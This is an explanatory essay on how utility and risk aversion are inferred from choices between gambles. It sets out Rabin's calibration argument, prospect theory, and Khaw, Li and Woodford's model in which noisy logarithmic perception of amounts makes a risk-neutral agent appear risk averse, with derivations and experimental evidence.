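# Inferring Utility from Risky Choices When Noisy Perception Can Look Like Risk Aversion

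## Utility functions, risk aversion and what a choice is taken to reveal

Economists infer what an agent values from its choices between gambles, and AI researchers have borrowed the method for AI systems. They describe the agent's values with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. When an agent turns down bets that pay better than fair odds, researchers usually infer that its utility function flattens as the money grows, so that the second dollar matters less to it than the first. This inference assumes that the agent perceives the bets accurately.

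An agent that cares only about expected money should prefer a 50% chance of 10.5 cents, which pays 5.25 cents on average, to 5 cents for certain. If it refuses the gamble, 10.5 cents may be worth less than twice as much to it as 5 cents. Or it may care only about expected money but perceive the two amounts imprecisely, in which case a sensible correction for the imprecision can lead it to choose the certain 5 cents. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) develops the second explanation in detail. In its account, a person can repeat both amounts back correctly and still decide by a quick, approximate sense of their size.

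A single refusal fits both explanations equally well, but it is a mistake under only one of them. An agent with a concave utility function for money got what it wanted, while an agent with an imprecise sense of the amounts gave up, on average, a quarter of a cent that it would have preferred to have.

### Expected utility and the shape of the curve

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is √x, and it is offered a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The two outcomes have utilities of 10 and 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. The agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is therefore $25, the sure amount it finds exactly as good. The required premium is the ratio of a gamble's expected value to the sure amount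 at which the agent picks each half the time. Here the expected value is $50, twice the certainty equivalent, so the required premium is 2. A required premium of 1 means that the agent is risk neutral.

The square root is a concave function, meaning its graph bends downwards, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Concavity raises the required premium above 1 because a possible gain adds less utility than an equal possible loss takes away. A straight-line utility function gives a premium of exactly 1, and a convex one, which bends upwards, gives a premium below 1. "Apparent risk aversion" covers any choices in which a person accepts only better-than-fair bets, whether or not a concave utility function is the cause.

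### From choices to a utility function

Revealed preference treats an agent's choices as the evidence for what it prefers. For choices among a finite list of certain outcomes, the method requires only that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that its preferences do not form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Any numbers that rank the outcomes in the same order as the agent does then represent its preferences, and only the order of the numbers has meaning.

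Choices between gambles reveal more about an agent's utility than choices between certain outcomes, but they have to meet more consistency conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), set out conditions under which an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility. Besides comparability and the absence of circular preferences, the modern textbook version has two conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the remaining 70% chance gives the same outcome in both cases.

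These conditions allow an observer to build the utility function from choices. The observer assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By independence, the observer may replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble. This reduces the complicated gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the gamble's expected utility. Moscati works through an example with money in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Someone is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 with probability 0.4. With u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, u($600) must be 0.6. If the same person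 is indifferent between $1,000 and a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and $500 with probability 0.8, then u($10,000) = 5. A 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, therefore has expected utility 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, which gives the testable prediction that this person will be indifferent between that gamble and $600.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, as the zero and the size of a degree are on a thermometer. If u represents an agent's choices, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because the ranking of expected utilities stays the same. Any other change alters the ranking of some gambles. Squaring √x, for instance, gives x, which keeps sure amounts in the same order but describes a risk-neutral agent with a certainty equivalent of $50 instead of $25. It therefore makes sense to say that the step in utility from A to B is twice the step from B to C, but not that one outcome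 has twice the utility of another. Because the sizes of these steps can be compared, the curvature of the function carries information about risk.

Moscati points out that the formal conditions assume an agent who understands probabilities correctly, even awkward ones such as 16.67%, does not distort them, and gets no pleasure or displeasure from gambling itself. An agent who perceives the same amounts differently from one occasion to the next can violate the conditions even if it only wants to maximise expected money. Even where the conditions hold, philosophers and economists dispute whether the resulting utilities measure how much the agent cares about the outcomes or only summarise its choices.

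### Rabin's calibration argument

A concave utility function over total wealth easily explains caution about large stakes, but not caution about 5 cents. Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, so an agent with smooth utility should be almost exactly risk neutral when the stakes are tiny. Someone who owns $10,000 and has logarithmic utility, a standard concave form, would take the gamble in the opening choice as soon as its prize exceeded 10 cents by 0.000025 of a cent. A curve could bend sharply enough to explain a refusal at 10.5 cents, but it would also affect choices about larger bets.

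The economist Matthew Rabin made those consequences precise in 2000. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, an agent refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. The refusal means that gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would remove. If the utility function is concave, losing $100 removes at most 10/11 as much utility as losing $110 would. Each $110 increase in wealth therefore adds less than 10/11 as much utility as the previous $110 increase.

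If the $110 just below the agent's present wealth is worth one unit of utility, each successive $110 above that wealth is worth less than 10/11 of a unit, then less than (10/11)², and so on. This infinite series adds up to 10, so no prize can be worth more than 10 units. Going down, the $110 steps are worth 1, then more than 1.1, then more than 1.21. Losing eight steps, or $880, therefore takes away more than 11.4 units. An agent that refuses the modest bet at every wealth level must also refuse a coin flip that risks $880 to win any sum. Rabin stated the result for a loss of $1,000. He also gave a version for agents that refuse the modest bet only while their wealth is below $300,000. At $290,000, such an agent turns down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining about $12 million.

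The opening choice, which involves only pennies, leads to the same conclusion. Exponential utility gives an agent the same attitude to a bet at every wealth level. If an agent with this utility refuses the 50% chance of 10.5 cents, it must also refuse every coin flip that could lose it 40 cents, however large the prize.

Two assumptions in the argument are open to question. The first is that nobody would behave so absurdly with large bets. Khaw and colleagues grant that this is an appeal to introspection, but they also cite experiments by Cox and colleagues (2013) in which subjects chose among both small and large bets in ways that no concave utility function fits. The second is that utility attaches to total wealth. Some economists reply that expected utility theory never required this, and that a utility function over the income from each bet escapes the argument. Their opponents answer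 that a function over gains and losses, measured from the agent's position at the time of each bet, is already a different theory.

That different theory is prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and it has become the standard repair. It replaces the utility function with a value function over changes from a reference point, often the agent's current position. This function is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. The extra steepness for losses is called loss aversion. A weighting function also replaces the probabilities with weights, so the agent chooses as if small probabilities were larger, and large ones smaller, than stated. This is called probability weighting. The value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its weight.

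If losses count double and everything else is linear, an agent refuses to risk $100 for $110, because 110 is less than 200, but accepts risking $880 for $2,000. Loss aversion affects the opening choice only if the agent treats the 5 cents as already its own, so that the gamble becomes a bet to lose 5 cents or gain 5.5. Curvature for gains can also make the agent prefer the sure 5 cents. With the value function x^0.88, an exponent that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, half the value of 10.5 cents is about 3.96 and the value of 5 cents is about 4.12. The function keeps getting steeper as it approaches zero, so it never straightens out and the risk premium remains at any stake.

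Prospect theory thus attributes caution over small stakes to people's preferences. Khaw and colleagues find this unsatisfying because those preferences seem to harm the people who hold them. Someone who turns down a long run of slightly favourable small bets almost certainly gives up money. They concede that this does not refute the theory and say only that such costly behaviour needs an explanation. A defender of the preference account can fairly answer that people may simply dislike losing, and that this dislike is not an error just because it costs them money.

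### Choices that change on repetition

Early experiments showed that an agent's choice between the same two options can vary, although the theory above treats it as fixed. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, called the experiment in Mosteller and Nogee's *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951) perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. Moscati describes the procedure. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and used it to play poker dice. The experimenters showed a hand of five numbers and named a prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won the prize if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if it did not. Subjects knew the odds for every hand.

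Mosteller and Nogee made the same offers repeatedly over several months, and subjects often accepted an offer on one occasion and refused it on another. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had found the same fluctuation when people judged which of two lights was brighter, and Mosteller and Nogee drew on his work. They counted a subject as indifferent at the prize for which the subject accepted the offer half the time, and derived the utility function from these points. They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1, then found the sums of money worth 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101 units to each subject. The students tended to have concave curves and the guardsmen convex ones, so the guardsmen tended to be risk seeking on this measure. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, they found the predictions "not so good as might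 be hoped".

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2018), in the working-paper version of *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, reproduce the graph of one subject's responses to one hand, in which the share of acceptances climbs gradually as the prize grows and crosses 50% at about 10.7 cents. They describe the bet as paying 5 cents for a 50% chance of the prize, which gives a required premium of 5.35/5 = 1.07. In the original bet, which was slightly different, the hand was 55221. Of the 7,776 possible rolls, 2,586 beat it, so the subject had about a one-in-three chance of winning the prize and otherwise lost 5 cents. A fair prize is about 10 cents under either description, and the subject wanted more than that.

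The extra 0.7 cents can be explained in several ways. Mosteller and Nogee took it as a sign of a concave utility function. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that one could just as plausibly assume that utility is linear in money and use the same data to infer distorted probabilities. For this subject the distortion would be small: an agent with linear utility is indifferent at 10.7 cents if it treats the chance of winning as 32% when it is really 33%. Imprecise perception of the amounts could also explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues also mention that each subject had a card throughout the experiment that showed, in effect, whether an offer was better or worse than fair. Anyone who wished to maximise expected money could have followed the card, but none of the subjects consistently did, which is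 a problem for any account on which they simply wanted more money.

Khaw and colleagues point out that a utility function alone cannot produce the gradual climb in acceptances. Expected utility theory predicts that acceptances jump from none to all at the indifference point. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, thought that if every change of mind counted as indifference, indifference would turn up almost everywhere. A utility function therefore has to be combined with a model of how choices vary.

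The most common companion is the logit choice rule, in which the log odds of choosing one option over another are proportional to their difference in utility. For options A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B),

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[U(A) − U(B)])),

where λ is a positive number that measures the precision of choice. With λ near 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it picks the better option almost every time. If utility is simply money in cents and λ = 4, an agent that faces the opening choice has a utility difference of 0.25 in favour of the gamble and accepts it about 73% of the time. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic models of behavior* gives a practical reason for using some such rule: under a deterministic model a single inconsistent choice has probability zero, and no statistical estimate can survive that.

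The rule lets an observer learn from how often an agent picks an option as well as which option it picks. If an agent picks A over B more often than it picks C over D, the utility gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. Davidson and Marschak built a theory of utility measurement on this principle and saw that it fails when people always make the same choice. People always take 6 cents over 5 cents and always take a fortune over nothing, so the principle would imply that the two utility gaps are equal. The scale of utility is also still arbitrary under the rule, since doubling every utility and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

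Under the logit rule, the 50% point falls exactly where the two utilities are equal. This assumes that an agent facing the same choice many times picks the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time, an assumption that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak made explicit. Given that assumption, Mosteller and Nogee could correctly infer utility from the 50% point, because randomness makes choices less consistent without shifting that point. The assumption suits response noise, which is random variation that enters after the agent has valued the options. Encoding noise is random variation in the internal representation of a stated amount or probability, before any valuation, and it can shift the 50% point away from where the utilities are equal.

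### Estimating an amount from a noisy signal

Suppose an agent cannot observe an amount directly, but receives an internal signal equal to the true amount plus a random error. It also has a prior, which describes how likely it considered each amount before receiving the signal. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying each amount's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability that this amount would have produced the signal, and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, whose average, the posterior mean, is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

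When the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple form. Let the prior have standard deviation σ and the error standard deviation ν. Then

posterior mean = β × signal + (1 − β) × prior mean, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

The shrinkage weight β lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the signal is precise compared with the range of amounts the agent expects, and close to 0 when the signal is mostly noise. Moving the estimate towards the prior is called shrinkage. It improves the estimate on average because middling amounts are more common, so an unusually high signal is more likely to come from a middling amount with an upward error than from a higher amount with a downward error.

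Suppose an agent cares only about expected money and expects amounts of around 8 cents, with σ = 3 cents and ν = 1 cent, so that β = 9/10. A signal of 10.5 cents yields an estimate of 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 10.25 cents, and a signal of 5 cents yields 5.3 cents. If the agent faces the opening choice and its signals are exactly right, it values the gamble at half of 10.25, or 5.125 cents, and the sure payment at 5.3 cents, so it refuses the gamble. Across many repetitions the signals vary, and it accepts about 43% of the time. It reaches 50% only when the prize is about 10.9 cents, a required premium of 1.09. An economist who inferred its utility from the 50% point would draw a concave curve, even though the agent's utility is a straight line. Khaw and colleagues apply the same formula to the logarithms of amounts, which keeps the premium the same for small bets of every size.

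The refusal in this example depends on the agent using one prior for both amounts. That prior pulls both estimates towards 8 cents, which lowers the agent's estimate of the prize and raises its estimate of the sure payment. If the agent had learned that prizes in this setting average 10.5 cents and sure payments average 5 cents, it would shrink each estimate towards the corresponding average. It would accept the gamble about 60% of the time with the same noise.

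## How noisy perception of amounts makes a risk-neutral agent look risk averse

A one-cent error matters a lot for an amount of 5 cents but hardly at all for $20, so a model of noisy perception has to specify how the noise changes with the amount. Khaw and colleagues assume that the noise is proportional to the amount, so an agent that is typically off by 7% on 5 cents is also off by about 7% on $20. With a suitable prior, an agent that cares only about expected money then demands the same percentage premium on small bets, whatever their size.

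### Approximate amounts behind exact numerals

The assumption comes from research on how people judge quantities at a glance. People who compare two clouds of dots without counting tell 20 from 25 about as well as they tell 40 from 50. Their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, which psychologists call Weber's law. When people estimate the size of a single cloud, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the average estimate. Both findings follow if the brain represents a number by its logarithm plus a random error with the same spread for every number, because equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. The estimates also show shrinkage, meaning that people overestimate fairly small clouds and underestimate large ones. The number at which overestimation changes to underestimation depends on the range of numbers in the experiment.

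A person who reads $34.13 knows the exact figure but may still perceive its size only approximately. This imprecision differs from misreading digits, which would confuse $34.13 with $44.13 more easily than with $34.89. Khaw and colleagues rely on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed that the brain represents numbers as digits for written arithmetic, as words for counting and memorised facts, and as approximate sizes for comparison and estimation. Several findings suggest that people use approximate sizes even when they read numerals. People take longer to say which of two numerals is larger when the numbers are close together on a compressed scale. Some patients with brain injuries cannot do simple sums but still make fairly accurate approximate judgments. When Dehaene and Marques (2002) asked people to estimate product prices, the spread of the answers grew in proportion to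 the price, although people had learned the prices as numerals and answered in numerals.

Khaw and colleagues do not expect this rough sense of size to govern every choice. They expect no errors when people choose between a certain $20 and a certain $22, since anyone who can count knows that $22 is more. They also accept that people can calculate an expected value exactly if they make the effort.

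Researchers have not reached a consensus on whether numerals and dots share one system in the brain, according to *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*. Marlair, Crollen and Lochy (2022), in *A shared numerical magnitude representation evidenced by the distance effect*, recorded brain activity while digits, number words, dot patterns and finger configurations flashed by, and found a clear response to a change of number across the formats. Brain imaging in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* gave a more mixed result, with only one of the brain's maps for numbers of dots also responding to Arabic numerals. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, found that the extra difficulty of comparing larger numerals depends mainly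 on how often people encounter the symbols, not on the ratios of their values. They later reported, in *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* (2018), that the noisy logarithmic model systematically misfits comparisons of numerals.

The model of risky choice assumes that people perceive amounts with errors that grow in proportion to the amount, but not that dots and numerals share a brain area. If numerals turn out to be processed by a separate system, the assumption about errors loses much of its outside support and has to be justified mainly by how well it fits choices.

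### From noisy signals to a choice rule

Let the agent choose between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. It knows p exactly and never mistakes zero for a positive amount. For each of the two amounts it receives a signal,

r_x ~ N(log X, ν²) and r_c ~ N(log C, ν²),

where N(m, v) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and log is the natural logarithm. The two errors are independent, and a ν of 0.07 means a typical error of about 7%.

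Before it receives the signals, the agent believes that log X and log C are drawn independently from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²). Under this prior, X and C are therefore log-normal, so they are always positive and their distribution has a long tail of large values.

On the logarithmic scale, prior and error are both normal, so the earlier shrinkage formula applies. The agent's estimate of log X is β·r_x + (1 − β)·μ, with β = σ²/(σ² + ν²), and the remaining uncertainty has variance (1 − β)σ². To compare expected payments, however, the agent needs the average of X itself. The average of a log-normal amount is e raised to the mean of its logarithm plus half the variance, which gives

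E[X | r_x] = e^(α + βr_x), where α = (1 − β)(μ + σ²/2).

The estimate of C has the same form, with r_c in place of r_x. An agent that wants as much money as possible on average takes the gamble when

p · E[X | r_x] > E[C | r_c].

The agent can have any smooth utility function over its total wealth. Over small stakes such a function is almost linear, so the rule that maximises expected money also maximises expected utility.

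Taking logarithms of both sides turns the rule into log p + βr_x > βr_c. The constant α cancels, and the prior mean μ goes with it, so whether the agent expects cents or dollars makes no difference. It accepts when

r_x − r_c > β⁻¹ log(1/p).

The difference between the signals has mean log(X/C) and variance 2ν², because the variances of two independent errors add up. The probability that the agent takes the gamble is therefore

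P(accept) = Φ[(log(X/C) − β⁻¹ log(1/p)) / (√2 ν)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The agent accepts half the time when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens at X/C = (1/p)^(1/β). With perfect perception the ratio would be 1/p. Since 1/β − 1 equals ν²/σ², the required premium pX/C simplifies to

required premium = (1/p)^(ν²/σ²).

The premium exceeds 1 because shrinkage on a logarithmic scale compresses ratios. When the prize is twice the sure amount, the agent's estimate of the prize is typically only 2^β times its estimate of the sure amount, which is less than twice. Noise without shrinkage would not raise the premium above 1. As σ grows without limit, β approaches 1, and the agent's choices still vary, but it accepts a fair bet half the time. A logarithmic scale without noise would not raise the premium either, because the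 agent could convert each logarithm back to the exact amount.

The encoding noise ν sets how gradually the probability of accepting the gamble rises with the prize and, through β, the prize at which it crosses 50%. Agents with noisier perception and the same prior should therefore choose less consistently and appear more risk averse.

### Fitting Mosteller and Nogee's subject

Khaw and colleagues fit the model to the subject whose acceptance rate rose gradually with the prize, treating the bet as a choice between 5 cents and an even chance of the prize. Their values of σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07 give a shrinkage weight of 0.0676/0.0725, or about 0.932, so the agent is indifferent when X/C = 2^(1/0.932), or about 2.10. The model's acceptance rate is 6% for a prize of 9 cents, 31% for the fair prize of 10 cents, 68% for 11 cents and 91% for 12 cents.

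These parameters put the 50% point at 10.5 cents and the required premium at 1.05, or 5%. Khaw and colleagues give about 10.7 cents and 7%, which they read from the graph. With the same prior, ν would have to be about 0.08 to produce 10.7 cents. At the fitted values, the agent chooses an even chance of 10.5 cents over a certain 5 cents 49% of the time.

Khaw and colleagues argue that such values are plausible. They point out that 0.07 is less than half the noise people show when they compare clouds of dots, and that one would expect numerals to be less noisy than dots. For the prior, they compare σ = 0.26 with the prizes in the experiment, whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.34. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, adds that the range of prizes spans about 4.5 of the prior's standard deviations, which is reasonable for draws from such a distribution.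 The difference between 0.26 and 0.34 still matters, because an agent that used the actual spread of 0.34, with the same noise, would require a premium of only 1.03.

The sure amount also fits the model poorly because it was always 5 cents. A subject who had learned this would have no reason to treat it as a new draw from the same distribution as the prizes.

### Why the premium survives at small stakes

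The formula for the required premium contains neither X nor C, so an agent with the fitted parameters demands about 5% more than a fair bet whether the sure amount is 5 cents, $5 or $500. An agent with a smooth concave utility function over wealth demands almost nothing extra when the sure amount is 5 cents.

Rabin's calibration argument treats every refusal of a modest bet as evidence about a single utility curve over wealth, so it does not apply to the noisy agent. This agent's refusals come from shrinkage in its perception of the amounts on offer and imply nothing about how it values wealth. They therefore do not compound into extreme risk aversion at larger stakes. Offered $1,000 for certain or an even chance of a larger prize, the agent takes the gamble more often than not once the prize passes about $2,103. A concave utility function could add further risk aversion when the stakes are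 large relative to the agent's wealth.

Fitting a value function to the agent's 50% points would give x^0.932, applied to the amounts in each choice separately. This is close to Tversky and Kahneman's x^0.88, and both functions imply a constant percentage premium even at the smallest stakes. Prospect theory must assume that people value each gain on its own and not as part of their wealth. In the noisy-perception account, people care only about their wealth, but they must represent each amount separately before adding it to anything else.

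### Losses

When the amounts are losses, the same shrinkage makes the agent look risk seeking. Suppose it must either lose C for certain or lose X with probability p. To minimize its expected loss, it gambles when p · E[X | r_x] < E[C | r_c], the reverse of the rule for gains. The larger loss seems less than twice as bad as a loss half its size, so the gamble looks attractive. With the parameters fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's subject, the agent takes a fair gamble over gains 31% of the time and the same gamble with losses in place of gains 69% of the time.

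Kahneman and Tversky reported this reversal in 1979 and called it the reflection effect. *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk* (Woodford, 2025) discusses their best-known pair of problems. In one, people imagine they have received 1,000 and choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84% chose the sure gain. In the other, they imagine they have received 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% chose the gamble. Both problems offer a final gain of 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so no stable preference over final wealth explains the switch.

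In the noisy account, the agent adds its estimate of the initial gift to both options, so the gift cancels. It then compares the remaining amounts, as gains in one problem and as losses in the other. However, if it uses the same prior and noise for gains and losses, the two percentages should be equal, so the gap between 84% and 69% needs another explanation.

Khaw and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the reversal is not fundamentally different from prospect theory's, because in both theories each additional dollar, won or lost, makes less of an impression than the one before. They also explain why an agent that cares only about its total wealth would behave this way.

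Risk aversion is harder to explain with this model when a bet combines a gain with a loss. If gains and losses share one prior, an agent offered an even chance of gaining G or losing L accepts more than half the time whenever G exceeds L. It would usually accept Rabin's bet to lose $100 or gain $110, the bet whose refusal created the puzzle. Khaw and colleagues show that the model can produce loss aversion if the agent expects losses to be larger or more spread out than gains. Their formulas imply that, for the agent to accept more than half the time, the gain must then exceed the loss by a factor of (M_L/M_G)^(ν²/σ²), where M_L and M_G are the agent's expected average loss and gain. With the noise and prior fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's subject, the agent would refuse Rabin's bet more than half the time only if it expected losses to be at least 3.7 times as large as gains. To demand a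 gain twice the loss, it would have to expect losses about 14,000 times as large. Much noisier perception would lower these figures, but Khaw and colleagues leave open whether the necessary priors are realistic.

### If the noise had a fixed size in cents

The constant percentage premium depends on the logarithmic scale. Woodford writes the signal more generally as N(m(Y), ν²) for an amount Y, where m can be any increasing function. He explains that he and his co-authors chose the logarithm because it fits the errors people make when estimating numbers of dots. The simplest alternative is m(Y) = Y, which gives errors of the same size in cents for every amount. The result for this case is derived here for comparison and does not come from their papers.

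Let both amounts have the normal prior N(μ, σ²), now in cents. The agent's estimate of the prize is βr_x + (1 − β)μ, and its estimate of the sure amount is βr_c + (1 − β)μ. It gambles when

p[βr_x + (1 − β)μ] > βr_c + (1 − β)μ.

The signals are correct on average, and their errors are symmetric, so the agent accepts half the time when the two sides are equal at r_x = X and r_c = C. Solving for X gives

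X = C/p + (1 − β)μ(1 − p)/(βp).

The fair prize is C/p, and the second term does not depend on C, so the agent requires the same surcharge in cents over the fair prize on every bet with the same odds. In the earlier example (μ = 8, σ = 3, ν = 1), the surcharge on an even chance is 0.89 cents. The table compares that agent with the logarithmic agent fitted to Mosteller and Nogee's subject.

| Sure amount | 50% point, fixed noise in cents | Required premium | 50% point, logarithmic noise | Required premium |
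|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cents | 5.89 cents | 1.18 | 5.26 cents | 1.05 |
| 5 cents | 10.89 cents | 1.09 | 10.52 cents | 1.05 |
| 7.5 cents | 15.89 cents | 1.06 | 15.77 cents | 1.05 |

Both agents care only about expected money, yet both still show a risk premium at small stakes. With fixed noise, the premium grows as the stakes shrink. An observer who assumed the wrong scale for the noise would misjudge how the agent's caution changes with the stakes.

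To tell the two kinds of noise apart, an experimenter has to mix small and large stakes in one session. If the stakes changed only between sessions, the agent might adopt a new prior for each session. If its noise also grew with the prior, a surcharge that was fixed within each session would look like a constant percentage across sessions.

### Choices at six stake sizes

Khaw and colleagues mixed the stakes in this way. They recruited 20 people at Columbia University and gave each between 280 and 648 choices, in sessions of 14 to 37 minutes. Each choice was between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a prize. The sure amount was $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70, $22.20 or $31.40, each about √2 times the one before. The prize was one of nine multiples of the sure amount, ranging from one to four and spaced equally on a logarithmic scale. The same choices came up repeatedly in random order. They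 avoided round numbers so that subjects would judge the options by feel rather than arithmetic, and kept the probability at 58% so that subjects could know it precisely.

The model predicts that acceptance depends only on the ratio X/C. Khaw and colleagues plotted the share of acceptances against that ratio for each sure amount, and the six curves nearly coincide. On the logarithmic scale, the curves for the five smaller amounts have slopes between 2.40 and 2.54. The curve for $31.40 is flatter, with a slope of 1.84, but it is based on only 696 choices, compared with 1,476 for each of the others, because some subjects never saw that amount.

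To test the prediction, Khaw and colleagues compared a two-parameter model, which uses a single curve for all stakes, with a twelve-parameter model, which uses a separate curve for each sure amount. They fitted both models to three quarters of the choices, penalised the extra parameters, and tested the models' predictions on the rest. They summarised the results as a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds in favour of one model over another. With all subjects pooled, the Bayes factor favours the single curve by more than 400,000 to 1.

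When each subject has their own parameters, the Bayes factor exceeds 10⁶⁷⁴. Almost all of this comes from the held-out choices. Twelve parameters per person are too many to fit to a few hundred choices, and the separate curves predicted the held-out quarter very badly. The Bayes factor therefore reflects how badly the flexible model overfitted and should not be read as a measure of how exactly the single curve holds.

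The published coefficients show signs of a departure from a single curve, since they imply that the required premium rises from about 1.20 at $5.55 to 1.29 at $11.10 and 1.33 at $31.40. A conventional likelihood-ratio test on the pooled data would reject a single curve (the statistic is 43, and the threshold at the 0.001 level is about 30), but that test treats all choices as independent, even those by the same person. Part of the rise comes from one subject, who was risk seeking at the two lowest sure amounts, risk averse from $11.10 upwards, and never gambled at $22.20. Still, the premium changes little compared with the nearly sixfold range of stakes, and it would have fallen if subjects had required a fixed extra amount in dollars.

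The model predicts how often a person accepts each offer, so testing it requires many choices per person, and each of the twenty participants made hundreds. The small sample still limits what the experiment can establish about people in general. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports that later studies with similar designs have replicated the finding that acceptance depends mainly on the ratio. Results from other designs vary more. Holt and Laury (2002) multiplied the stakes of their gambles by as much as 90 and found almost no change in hypothetical choices, but with real money their subjects became more risk averse as the stakes grew.

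The 2022 paper also reports an experiment in which 28 subjects stated how much they would pay for a gamble. As the prize grew, their bids fell relative to the gamble's expected value, most clearly when the chance of winning was small. Khaw and colleagues argue that the same logarithmic noise can produce both results. In a choice, the agent shrinks its noisy estimate of the sure amount on offer towards a prior. To make a bid, it looks for a dollar figure that matches its sense of the gamble's value. The possible figures are the same on every trial, so the agent has no reason to shrink its estimate of any of them, even though it perceives them noisily.

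They also concede that the 2021 experiment cannot distinguish a noisy sense of the prize from an imprecise memory of the gamble's expected value. The probability never changed, so the expected value was always 58% of the prize. Subjects who calculated it correctly but remembered it imprecisely would have made the same choices as subjects with a noisy sense of the prize.

### Concave utility with response noise

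A more familiar explanation combines a concave utility function for the money won with response noise. Khaw and colleagues tested two versions, both of which use a power function for utility and add a random error to each option's expected utility. One draws the errors from a normal distribution, and the other from the distribution that yields the logit choice rule. Like the noisy-perception model, each has two free parameters.

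These rival models also imply a constant required premium, because a power function preserves ratios, but they mispredict how consistently subjects choose. Quadrupling all the amounts in a choice increases the difference in expected utility while the random errors stay the same size, so subjects should follow their preferences much more reliably. The curves should therefore be steeper at $22.20 than at $5.55, but they were not.

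With pooled data, the Bayes factor in favour of noisy perception is about 10⁹³ against the logit version and even larger against the other version. When each subject has separate parameters, it is still above 10²⁶ against the logit version, the closest competitor. These factors are so large because they accumulate over thousands of choices. On held-out choices, the probability that the noisy-perception model gave to what people chose was, on average, only about 0.5% higher than that given by the logit model with separate parameters.

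Several extensions of the rival models did no better once Khaw and colleagues penalised the extra parameters. They tried a more flexible family of utility functions, and they let subjects treat the 58% chance as smaller than it was, as prospect theory allows. They also considered a model in which the utility function varies from trial to trial. This model implies that nobody ever chooses a 58% chance of an amount over the same amount for certain, but subjects did so 50 times out of 1,044. Those 50 choices don't easily fit noisy perception either, since anyone can see that the sure amount is better without estimating anything. Lapses of attention may explain them.

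The comparison counts against response noise of a fixed size but does not rule out concave utility. A power utility function with errors that grow in proportion to the stakes can predict exactly the same choices as noisy perception. Khaw and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent of this kind, based on a theory in which people give more weight to outcomes that stand out.

Among the 19 subjects whose choices depended mainly on the ratio, those with flatter curves tended to demand higher premiums, as the noisy-perception model predicts if people differ mostly in ν. In standard utility models, curvature and response noise are separate parameters that need not vary together.

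### How much depends on the prior

The pooled curve in the experiment implies ν of about 0.30, σ of about 0.44 and a required premium of about 1.27, all far above the values for Mosteller and Nogee's subject. Pooling exaggerates the noise, because the average of several steep curves with different midpoints is flatter. Even so, the estimate of ν is strikingly high, at about four times the 0.07 that Khaw and colleagues defended as suitable for numerals. The prior is also narrower than the distribution of payments in the experiment, since the logarithms of the six sure amounts alone have a standard deviation of nearly 0.6.

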